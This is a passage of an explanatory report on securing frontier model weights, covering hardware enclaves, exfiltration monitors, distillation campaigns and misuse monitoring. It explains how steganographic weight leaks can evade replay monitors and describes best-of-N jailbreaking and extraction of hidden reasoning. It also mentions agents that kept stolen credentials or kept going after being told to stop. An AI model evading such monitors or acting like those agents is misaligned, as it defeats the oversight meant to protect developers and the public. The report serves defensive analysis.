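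The tests leave out the time it takes to start a protected machine and check its attestation. They also cover only one server, whereas developers often spread their largest models over several. Confidential mode stops network equipment from reading a GPU's memory directly, so data moving between servers has to take a slower path through the processors. The 3 per cent figure may therefore be too low for the biggest models. Even losing 10 per cent of capacity, though, would be a small loss compared with the cost of training the model.

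### Attacks on the hardware

Asad and Grunseid measured the overhead of the protection but did not test whether it works. The most serious doubts are about whether it works against people with physical access to the machine.

Intel's first TEEs used memory encryption that also detected tampering, but this did not scale to the terabytes of memory in modern servers. Allen and colleagues explain that Intel and AMD server processors switched to a faster method that always encrypts the same data to the same pattern. Someone who records the traffic between processor and memory can look for repeated patterns and work out secrets from them. In 2025, researchers exploited this weakness in an attack called TEE.Fail, using equipment inserted between a server's processor and its memory. The most valuable secret to steal would be a key that signs attestations, because its holder could make an unprotected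 machine pass as a protected one.

Intel's own documentation describes the weakness of the faster method. Allen and colleagues explain that these TEEs are designed to stop software attacks but not hardware tampering. A hacker could not carry out TEE.Fail over the internet, but a host could, because it owns the servers and can take one out of service for as long as it likes.

RAND's fourth security level requires a trusted execution environment (TEE) to protect against physical attack. According to elsiejang1, RAND found in 2024 that GPUs did not meet this condition. Some recent designs check that a machine is on a register of hardware in a secured data centre before accepting its attestation. This check helps against a thief with a stolen signing key, but gives less assurance against the company that runs the data centre.

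Attackers can exploit some flaws using only software, without physical access to the machine. Allen and colleagues describe one in Intel's processors, the ÆPIC Leak, which let attackers extract secrets from protected programs and forge attestations. A TEE is supposed to stop such attacks, and a developer relying on one has to install security updates quickly and stop trusting machines that lack them.

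Jain and colleagues explain that Nvidia's confidential mode controls who may read a GPU's memory but leaves the weights there unencrypted. (Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as encrypted in GPU memory too, but elsiejang1 agrees with Jain and colleagues.) Equipment attached directly to the memory could therefore recover the weights. Jain and colleagues did not demonstrate such an attack on a protected GPU, and it would be harder than tapping a server's main memory, because a GPU's memory sits in the same package as the chip.

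Jain and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker gets raw data out of an ordinary GPU. The attacker could be using another customer's machine on the same network, another GPU on the same high-speed connections, or a device plugged into the server. The attacker would not know which part of the model each piece of data belonged to, but serving software stores weights in long, orderly blocks, so the pieces are easy to reassemble. In one test, the researchers rebuilt 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours, assuming the attacker knew the model's design and one correct answer.

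The researchers' defence, CloakLM, scatters the weights randomly across the GPU's memory and moves them from time to time. With it running, they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes of the weights in the same eight hours, and the model ran at almost normal speed. CloakLM adds protection against neighbours and outsiders, but not against a dishonest host that controls the hypervisor or operating system, because such a host could read the map showing where each piece is.

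Protection also has to cover every machine running a model, because a single unprotected one can expose the weights it holds. Jain and colleagues identify Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a full rack of connected GPUs, as the largest group that one protected area can cover. Traffic between racks needs separate encryption.

### Methods that need no trusted chip

Cryptography could in principle remove the need to trust the chip maker. Fully homomorphic encryption could hide the weights from the host completely, but it remains very slow. *OpenPcc* reports that THOR, a 2025 system of this type, produces about 0.2 tokens per second on a GPU. At that rate, a 500-token reply would take about 42 minutes. If the developer encrypted the weights with its own key, the replies would also be encrypted with that key, so the developer would have to decrypt each one and would see the text unless it took further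 measures.

Multi-party computation splits each weight among several companies. Suppose a weight is 7. The developer gives one host the number 52 and another the number −45, and neither number reveals the weight. To multiply the weight by an input of 3, the hosts compute 156 and −135, which add up to 21, the right answer. If the input is secret too, the hosts have to exchange messages for each round of multiplications, and a language model needs billions of multiplications for every token.

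Splitting the numbers between hosts would suit a developer that distrusts each host but doubts that they would conspire. Amazon and Google, for example, could each hold half of every number, so a thief would have to steal from both. The obstacle is speed. Allen and colleagues report that PUMA, which they consider the best system of this type, needs roughly five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights, or about 42 hours for a 500-token reply.

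Some researchers combine cryptographic methods with a TEE. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Talaria, which keeps a customer's text inside a TEE that the customer controls and sends only the multiplications to the cloud's ordinary GPUs. Before sending a grid of data E, the TEE adds a random grid M to hide it. The GPU multiplies the sum by the weights W and returns (E + M)W, which equals EW + MW. The TEE then subtracts MW to get EW.

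The TEE has to compute MW without access to W. In Talaria, the TEE sends the GPU a non-secret grid P in advance and gets back PW. It then builds every mask as M = SP, where S is a fresh secret grid, so it can compute MW as S times PW. In tests, Talaria cut the share of the customer's tokens that an attacker in the cloud could reconstruct from over 97.5 per cent to 1.34 per cent, without changing the model's output.

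Talaria protects the customer but not the developer's weights, which remain readable on the cloud's GPUs. Currently, only a TEE can hide a frontier model's weights from the host while letting the model answer within seconds.

### Which hosts a developer no longer has to trust

A developer that trusts its host and fears only outsiders gains a second barrier, because a hacker who takes over the host's software still cannot read the weights. A developer gains the most when it trusts the host company but not every employee. An administrator with full control of a server's operating system cannot read the weights either. A technician would need special equipment and time alone with the machine, which an honest host's guards, cameras and access logs make hard to get.

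If the developer suspects the host company itself, the suspect controls the guards and logs. The developer can still make theft much harder by running the key service elsewhere, approving the software, and using chips whose attestations another company signs. The host would then have to secretly attack the hardware to copy the weights, rather than just change a few permissions. Such an attack would involve more people and a greater risk of discovery. TEE.Fail showed that these attacks can succeed against current server processors, so confidential computing reduces how much a developer must trust the host but doesn't eliminate the need for trust.

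Much the same is true of a government that pressures the host. A host ordered to hand over the weights can truthfully answer that it has only an encrypted file. The government could then seize the servers or demand access to them. If it also has power over the chip maker, it could try to force the company to sign a false attestation. The United States can pressure Intel, AMD and Nvidia because all three are American. A foreign government that controls only the data centre would have to attack the hardware.

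A platform that the host operates does not automatically provide any of these gains. On Bedrock, Amazon approves the code and checks the attestations. To have the same assurance, the developer would need to hold the key and check the attestations itself.

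## What can leave through a model's outputs?

Confidential computing can stop a host from reading the weights in a server's memory, but the model's answers still have to leave the server, and people with no right to the weights can exploit that. A thief who controls the server can send out the weight file, either openly or hidden inside replies. An ordinary customer may be able to calculate a few of the weights from the answers. A competitor can use distillation, which means training its own model on the answers, without obtaining the weights. Of these, only distillation is publicly known to have happened on a large scale.

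### How long the file takes to leave

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A network link that carries 10 gigabits a second, which is common in data centres, moves that in about 13 minutes. A link limited to 1 megabit a second needs about 93 days. If a developer caps the traffic that may leave the machines holding the weights at this lower rate, its security staff have about three months to notice a theft. The cap works only because the file is so large, and a stolen password would still get out in a fraction of a second.

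A cap on outgoing data has to apply to the whole service's total. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes an attacker who breaks into 10,000 servers and sends one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server may send 1 megabit a second, together they can send 10 gigabits a second, enough to steal 1 terabyte of weights in 800 seconds.

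A developer can't set the cap on outgoing data near zero, because customers are paying for the replies. A token of English text takes about four bytes, so 1 megabit a second carries roughly 30,000 tokens a second, far too few for a service with millions of users. Rinberg and colleagues write that providers often have to let hundreds of gigabytes in and out of their data centres each day. If a service sent out a terabyte a day, a thief who could disguise the weights as replies could take a terabyte of them in about a day.

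### Weights hidden in ordinary replies

Steganography means hiding a message inside innocent-looking data. At many points in a model's reply, two words would work equally well, and software that controls the choice can use one to mean 0 and the other to mean 1. The reply still reads normally, so simple filters, which look for long strings of numbers or improbable text, can miss the leak.

The defence that Rinberg and colleagues propose relies on a model's random choices being repeatable. Serving software picks each token using numbers derived from a starting value, the seed, so the same weights, prompt and seed should give the same reply. In their design, the service logs every prompt, reply and seed, and an isolated server with a trusted copy of the model replays a random sample. A token that differs from the replay may be a sign of tampering. Checking a reply takes less computing time than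 generating it, because the server can process the finished text in one pass.

The replay does not always match, even without tampering. GPUs round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen. An attacker's tampering can look like these ordinary mismatches. Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimate how likely each token was, given the seed and the usual rounding noise, and flag the least likely ones.

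In a test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion weights, an attacker who wanted to avoid being flagged could use less than 0.5 per cent of the output's capacity to carry information, while the false-positive rate stayed below 1 per cent. That slows a theft more than 200-fold, so copying a 1-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one, and by then the model might be worth much less.

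Their design assumes that nobody can tamper with the checking server or the logs, that the attacker cannot predict which replies the server will check, and that nobody can steal the hardware. These assumptions are reasonable if the attacker is a hacker who has taken over an inference server, but not if it is a dishonest host, which owns the hardware and, on a platform such as Bedrock, would probably run the checking server too.

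A patient thief could leak so little in each reply that no single one looked wrong. If the monitor responded by raising an alarm at every odd token, honest traffic would eventually set it off. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, add up the evidence over many replies instead. Their monitor keeps a score that starts at 1, and after each reply it multiplies the score by

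1 + λ(A − q)

After each reply, the monitor multiplies its score by 1 + λ(A − q). A is 1 if the reply differs from the replay at a point where the choice of token was not close, and 0 otherwise. q is a cautious estimate, from trusted traffic, of how often honest replies do this, and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. If q is 0.1 and λ is 5, a reply with such a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and a reply without one halves it. If 10% of honest replies have a mismatch, the average factor for honest traffic is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not tend to grow.

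The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. By Ville's inequality, a theorem in probability, honest traffic has at most a 0.5 per cent chance of ever reaching that score, however long the monitor runs. Allowing another 0.5 per cent for the risk that q is too low brings the maximum chance of a false alarm to 1 per cent. The full version averages seven such scores, each with its own definition of "close".

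In tests on four open-weight models, this monitor caught every simulated attack by a thief who did not know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 replies, and raised no false alarms. The 2025 rule missed all of those attacks and raised an alarm on every stream of honest replies. The comparison is a little harsh on the 2025 rule, because Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine evidence over time, and the new tests triggered an alarm at the first token their rule rated dangerous. The tests also do not overturn their limit on the speed of a leak.

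A thief who knows the seed can limit changes to tokens where the choice was nearly tied, which makes the leak much harder to spot. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor detected such a thief leaking 0.026 bits per token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose honest replies vary more, it detected no leaks within 250 replies at any rate tested, up to 0.030 bits per token.

At 0.030 bits per token, leaking a 1-terabyte file would take about 260 trillion tokens. A service that wrote a trillion tokens a day would need nearly nine months if every reply reached the thief, and about 72 years if only one in a hundred did. A 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or some 30 replies of the length used in the tests. Under confidential computing, the host lacks only that key, so developers have good reason to keep it away from the software that writes the replies, as Anthropic's loader design does.

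### Weights calculated from the answers

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) showed that an outsider can also learn something about a commercial model's weights through ordinary API access. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a grid of weights, W, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while h is usually a few thousand. The scores therefore cannot vary independently, and the way they vary together reveals h and, up to a mathematical transformation, W.

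For under $20, the researchers recovered this layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and found that h was 1,024 and 2,048 respectively. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. The result was a surprise because developers had treated these numbers as secret, but the method recovers only a small part of a model. In a trillion-weight model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and an h of 4,096, the layer holds about 410 million weights, or 0.04 per cent of the total, and the method does not recover the layers beneath it.

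The weakness came from letting customers both see the scores of the most likely tokens and raise or lower the score of any token. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers reported it. An API that returns only text, with no way to adjust the scores, gives an attacker far less information.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

A distiller ends up with its own weights, which can do some of what the original model can. Replays don't help against this, because the model did write every token. Traffic caps don't help either, because the volume is modest. Sixteen million replies of 2,000 tokens each would come to about 130 gigabytes, roughly an eighth the size of the trillion-weight file.

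Apple reportedly distils Gemini with Google's permission, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms forbid ordinary customers to train competing models on the outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of breaking those terms through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It later made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to the US Senate, according to Tom's Hardware (*Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*). OpenAI made its main disclosure in September, and Tom's Hardware reports the scale of the campaign in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

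| Who, according to the developer | Model | Scale | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude | Over 150,000 exchanges | Share of about 24,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Claude | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Share of about 24,000 |
| MiniMax | Claude | Over 13 million exchanges | Share of about 24,000 |
| Alibaba, April to June 2026 | Claude | 28.8 million exchanges | About 25,000 |
| A group that included people linked to Moonshot AI, July 2026 | OpenAI's models | 16,000 requests in two days | Over 4,000 |

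The three campaigns disclosed in February averaged about 670 exchanges per account, which would be too few to make any one account stand out. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that run large pools of accounts and replace each one that Anthropic closes. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation with other customers' requests. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by patterns such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

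Three American agencies backed the accusations in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) adds StepFun and Z.AI to the list and describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. It also states that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The advisory is careless in places, listing GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, though both came out after that period. China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", as ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports.

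How much the distillers gained is harder to establish than how much they collected. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that the gain depends partly on the number of outputs and partly on the computing power available for training. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model and were probably the work of a small team, but that Moonshot's and MiniMax's use was much broader. These figures make the advisory's claim about strategy more convincing for MiniMax and Alibaba than for DeepSeek, although the agencies may have evidence they did not publish.

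### Hidden reasoning and the defences around it

Distillers most want the model's reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer. Developers hide most of this text from customers. OpenAI sends it to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software returns with the next request so that OpenAI need not store it. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the July operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning in readable form, without breaking the encryption. OpenAI stopped the campaign by 28 July and has closed one of the routes. Independent researchers had found related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers' attacks stopped working after the companies responded.

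Hidden reasoning may also matter in a trade secret case. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that anyone with an account can get ordinary outputs, so they are hardly secret. It thinks a developer's case would be different if distillers had obtained full private reasoning, which the July operators were trying to get. A developer that won would still have to enforce the judgment against a company in China.

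Developers have relied mainly on technical measures. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence suggesting that the data distillers harvest from Claude has fallen by about 90 to 99 per cent, though a developer can measure only the extraction it detects. Anthropic now controls how reasoning moves between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it, and bans, limits or charges persistent abusers. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue.

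OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, reports results for automated attacks that adapt to the defences. Attempts to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

Hiding the reasoning may help less than these figures suggest. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on a stronger model's programming and defensive security work. One copy saw the exact reasoning and the other saw only what customers see. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the copy with the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, it stayed ahead only with the most computing power tested, and the other copy did better at lower levels.

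Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the warning signs of distillation, which include accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately. Besides blocking, the agencies suggest that developers subtly vary the answers they give to suspects, or move them to a weaker model without telling them. An honest customer mistaken for a distiller would then get worse answers and have no way of knowing why.

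Cloud hosting makes distillation harder to guard against, because distillers spread their requests across cloud platforms as well as the developers' own services. On Bedrock, a developer depends on Amazon to notice the part of a distillation campaign that runs there, unless the developer can review retained logs. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI still has to make sure copies of its models on partners' platforms have the same protections as its own service.

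Foreign companies have been buying logs of conversations that other people held with models through legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). These buyers can distill a model without querying it themselves, so the developer has no account of theirs to close, and they may never have agreed to its terms.

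## Who watches for misuse when the model runs on someone else's machines?

A developer has to see the traffic to catch people who distill its model or use it to plan cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. On a platform such as Bedrock, only Amazon sees that traffic. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic, Amazon and their customers repeatedly changed who keeps the records of what people ask Claude and who may read them.

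### Why one request is not enough

Developers run filters that examine each request as it arrives and can block it. The filters work even if nobody stores the request, but they are weak against attacks made up of many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. If each variation had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, at least one of 300 would succeed about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A filter with no memory treats the 300th attempt like the first, whereas stored records would show 300 near-identical prompts from one account.

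Use of a stolen password or access key is also hard to spot, because each of the thief's requests looks ordinary on its own. In September, Anthropic described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks over many steps) delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. An agent may cause harm that nobody intended, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into a database its user never asked it to open, or by carrying on after the user tells it to stop.

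Many customers nevertheless want zero data retention, a promise that nobody stores their prompts and outputs after the model has answered. A hacker can steal stored records, and a court can demand them. In The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero retention because it never had their data, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. Banks and law firms also have rules about who may see unpublished financial information or privileged documents. If a developer stores their data, these banks and firms may have to notify their clients and rewrite contracts.

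Amazon told Bedrock customers that the service neither stored their prompts and outputs nor shared them with model developers, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*.

### The June rule

Anthropic changed its policy on 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It put both in a new category, Covered Models, which Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines as models whose abilities substantially exceed those of earlier models and create elevated risk if misused. Anthropic added the 5.1 versions on 31 August and the 5.2 versions on 9 November.

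Customers of a Covered Model must let their prompts and outputs be stored for at least 30 days on every platform that sells the model. Older Claude models kept their existing terms. Anthropic already stored consumer subscribers' conversations, so the rule mainly affected organisations that had negotiated zero retention.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. The data is deleted after 30 days unless the system has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

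To use Fable 5 on Bedrock, a customer had to send a command that switched its account to a mode called "provider data share". AWS said at launch that this mode let it keep the customer's data and share it with Anthropic, and warned that the data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". But Anthropic told Bedrock customers that their retained data would stay in AWS.

Chris Farris of Securosis, a security research firm, noticed the contradiction and suggested that both statements could be true if the files sat in Amazon's storage while Anthropic's software and reviewers read them there. That would not have helped a customer who was worried about Anthropic's access rather than where the files were stored.

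### What customers objected to

Farris argued that customers had paid for Bedrock's neutrality, and that without it Bedrock was just Anthropic's service with fewer features. Anthropic also became a "sub-processor", a company that handles personal data on behalf of the customer's supplier. Regulated organisations would need to amend their contracts and find a new legal basis for each use of the model.

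Users quoted in InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* had the same concern. A German user called the rule a deal breaker. Someone at a healthcare organisation said it had the legal agreement it needed to share patient data with AWS, but none with Anthropic. The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes tests of AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

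AWS's rollout of the setting also drew criticism. Security teams had no warning, and a single command could change the setting for a whole account in a Region. The change was logged under a different source name from ordinary Bedrock activity, so a company's monitoring tools could miss it. AWS offered a control that let a company forbid data retention across all its accounts, but Farris found that the instructions for it were not available when the models launched.

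Anthropic acknowledged in a report that the rule would be unpopular and would pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow (Metz, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). OpenAI did not adopt a similar rule.

### Amazon's staff do the reviewing

When Fable 5.1 launched on 1 September, it required a different Bedrock mode, "aws_review". Amazon keeps the prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, and AWS told customers that Amazon personnel would do the human review without sharing anything with Anthropic. According to its documentation, AWS now labels the June mode "legacy" and treats customers who still use it the same way. Anthropic's customer contract still reserves the right to review prompts sent to Covered Models, but Amazon does not currently pass them on.

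The modes form a scale from storing nothing to sharing data with the developer. Each model has a minimum, and Bedrock rejects a request if the customer's setting is below it. A more permissive setting does not expose all of a project's traffic. Opus 4.8 allows zero retention, so Amazon stores none of its traffic even in a project that has agreed to review for Fable.

AWS's pages differ on how much its staff may read. The page on abuse detection limits human review to requests that a classifier has flagged, while the page on data retention allows AWS to review data from any request to these models. A cautious customer would plan for the broader wording.

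Amazon applies looser rules to OpenAI's closed models on the same platform. AWS says it retains only flagged traffic, for automated checks, and that eligible customers can ask it to retain nothing. Anthropic, by contrast, requires human review as a condition of selling its best models there.

The new mode helped customers that already trusted Amazon with their data, but not those whose rules forbade outsiders from reading it. It also left Anthropic dependent on Amazon's reviewers to recognise and report attacks. AWS's documentation on retention does not explain what those reviewers tell Anthropic.

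### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced another arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. Under EFS, the records go into the customer's own cloud storage, and the customer's staff review the alerts. More than 100 companies helped design it, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Eight of them, all members of a security group for large financial institutions, worked out who should hold the data and the keys, and when a person could look at the data.

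The system writes an encrypted record of each request to storage that the customer has set up with Amazon or Google. The record can include the prompt, the reply and the model's reasoning, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). The customer controls the encryption keys and access rules, and has its own log of who opened the files. Records stay in this storage for up to 28 days, according to CoinTurk's *Anthropic’ten iki yeni adım*, although Metz says 30 days are required.

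Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that the monitoring software runs occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but not their text. Abdullahi explains in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's security team investigates and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot open the conversations.

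The customer stores the records but cannot read them directly, because the system saves them in a protected format. A security team may therefore need its own copy of a conversation to judge whether the alert was right. Anthropic probably has a commercial reason for the format, since a readable archive of Claude's hidden reasoning in every customer's account would help people who want to train other models to imitate Claude.

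The customer cannot quietly turn the monitoring off. According to CoinTurk, Anthropic may suspend the service if the customer does not answer an alert within seven days, and a customer that withdraws the software's access to the storage can lose access to Claude.

### How far the rollout had got

EFS entered public beta on 23 November, after Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe had tried it privately. By the start of December, eligible organisations could use it on Anthropic's own Claude Platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Google Cloud. Support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

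On the Claude Platform, the arrangement covers requests through the main API but not automatically uploaded files, batch job results or sessions in Anthropic's managed agent service. Anthropic doesn't charge for the arrangement, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and data transfers.

In the meantime, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on its Fable models. The Bedrock arrangement was for internal use and due to end on 31 December 2026, after which Amazon would again store traffic for up to 30 days unless the customer had moved to EFS storage. During this period, Anthropic gave up the monitoring across requests that it had called necessary in June, although its real-time filters kept running and it could withdraw the arrangement. The customers were mostly established companies, which are unlikely to attack anyone themselves, but a thief can steal their credentials,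 and Anthropic had cited that danger as a reason for keeping records.

### OpenAI's parallel offer

OpenAI had previewed its own system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August, ten weeks after Anthropic's rule took effect. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises that the company's staff will not see customers' content even when the software flags it. The system looks for patterns across related requests, as Anthropic's does.

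Customers can keep the records on their own infrastructure. OpenAI was developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff would receive the category and severity of each alert and use them to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that disagreed could appeal and choose to share the relevant conversation.

The one exception to zero retention is for flagged images, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because American law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT accounts.

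In August, OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned to begin a wider rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. In late November, Metz reported that OpenAI was offering eligible customers zero retention on its most advanced models.

The table compares the arrangements. "Covered Models" here means Anthropic's.

| Arrangement | Who stores the records | Who holds the keys | Who runs detection | Who reviews alerts |
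|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock's original promise | Nobody | No stored records | AWS, automatically | Nobody |
| Covered Models on Bedrock, June 2026 | AWS or Anthropic; their accounts differed | Not stated | Anthropic | Anthropic's approved reviewers |
| Covered Models on Bedrock, from September | AWS | AWS | AWS | AWS staff |
| Covered Models on Anthropic's own platform | Anthropic | Anthropic, or the customer if eligible | Anthropic | Anthropic's approved reviewers |
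| Temporary zero retention, from September | Nobody | No stored records | Real-time filters only | No stored records to review |
| EFS on Bedrock or Google Cloud | Customer | Customer | Cloud provider, with Anthropic's software | Customer |
| EFS on Anthropic's own platform | Customer | Customer | Anthropic | Customer |
| OpenAI's system, customer's storage | Customer | Customer | OpenAI's software | Customer; OpenAI sees category and severity |
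| OpenAI's system, OpenAI's storage | OpenAI | Customer | OpenAI's software | Customer; OpenAI sees category and severity |

### When the customer reviews alerts about itself

How much a developer loses by letting customers review their own alerts depends on who is misusing the model. If a criminal has stolen a bank's access key, the bank is the victim and wants to stop the thief. It's also better placed than Anthropic to recognise the theft, because it knows which employees test its defences and which have never written attack code. The same holds for an agent that breaks into the bank's own database.

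The bank's interests are less clear if its agent has broken into someone else's system, because confirming the alert could expose the bank to a lawsuit. If the customer's managers are behind the misuse, they would be reviewing evidence against themselves. Anthropic would know that an alert had occurred and what type of harm it concerned, but it could not read the transcript to check a company's claim that its staff were doing authorised security testing. The seven-day deadline penalises a company for not answering, but not for answering falsely.

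Anthropic limits this danger by deciding which customers are eligible. A shell company that wants to develop malware is unlikely to pass the checks that a large bank passes. These checks help less when the customer is a software company with thousands of users of its own. Cognition, which sells AI programming agents, welcomed EFS because its customers' data and identities "never leave our side". If one of those users misuses Claude, Cognition has to investigate its own paying customer. Anthropic might not learn who the user was, and could struggle to stop that person from returning through another company's product.

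Anthropic may also find it harder to link the parts of an attack spread across several customers. The campaigns that distilled Claude used thousands of accounts, whose activity looked suspicious mainly when viewed together. If each scan covers only one customer's storage, as the design suggests, an attacker who divided the work among keys stolen from five companies might set off no alert at any of them. Anthropic could compare the alerts it received, but not the conversations that hadn't triggered one.

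Reviewers who read flagged conversations can also learn how attackers work, and one of Anthropic's reasons for the June rule was to catch new kinds of attack that its filters missed. Under EFS, Anthropic depends on what customers report and does not use their data to train its classifiers. It still learns from consumer accounts and from businesses on standard terms, which probably include most of the people trying to misuse its models. A developer sees even less on a classified network it cannot reach.

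For most eligible companies, the loss is probably small compared with the alternative. Some would otherwise have stayed on older models or moved to OpenAI, and Anthropic would not have seen any of their use of frontier models. The approach would be much riskier if Anthropic offered it to anyone who signed up.

### Where the analysis runs

Monitoring software has to read prompts unencrypted, wherever the customer keeps them, so a promise that no employee can see the data is weaker than a promise that no system can. The September comparison of the two companies' policies made this point. At the time, neither company had explained how its software would read the data or published an independent audit.

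In the November beta, the cloud provider runs Anthropic's monitoring software on Bedrock and Google Cloud, and the data stays in that provider's environment. On the Claude Platform, the customer gives Anthropic's monitoring systems permission to read its storage. A customer that holds the keys can therefore cut off access to the records, at the risk of losing the service, but the software can still read them while the service runs.

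The accounts of the beta do not establish whether the software decrypts the records inside a trusted execution environment, or whether a customer can check which version is running. Attestation could settle both questions if the customer's key service released the key only to an approved version of the scanner. Without such a check, the customer has to trust that an update will not add anything to the alerts beyond a category and an identifier.

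Anthropic faces a similar problem on Bedrock, where both it and customers have to trust Amazon to scan all the traffic and pass on every alert. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says in Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I* (2026) that when one provider supplies much of the infrastructure and the security controls, organisations still need ways to test those controls.

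The rules for what counts as suspicious are also largely secret. Anthropic names broad targets, such as offensive cyber capabilities, biological capabilities and stolen credentials, but it did not disclose in its September announcement how long a period the software examines at once. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that this matters for judging what an attacker could hide by spacing out requests. Publishing the exact rules would help attackers, so an independent audit would be more practical than full disclosure.

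It is also unsettled whether a court could demand logs stored on a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the developer. The old form of zero retention left no logs to demand. A bank that adopts EFS creates up to four weeks of records that its own staff cannot read.

OpenAI is trying to go further by testing private inference, which would hide prompts and replies from OpenAI even while its technology processes them. The misuse checks would then presumably have to run inside the protected hardware too. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on this kind of infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. If a customer disputed a ban, for example, nobody at OpenAI could read the conversation unless the customer handed it over. Customers would also need a way to approve each new version of the detection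 software.

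## What control remains inside a customer's closed network?

When a bank reviews its own alerts, Anthropic still learns that an alert occurred. On a classified military network, which outsiders cannot reach, the developer may not learn even that, and may be unable to read prompts, count users or switch the model off. In 2026 two American courts considered whether Anthropic still had power over copies of Claude that it could not reach, and whether that power endangered the military. Meanwhile, OpenAI agreed with the Pentagon on a design that lets OpenAI keep running its own safeguards.

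### How Claude runs on military networks

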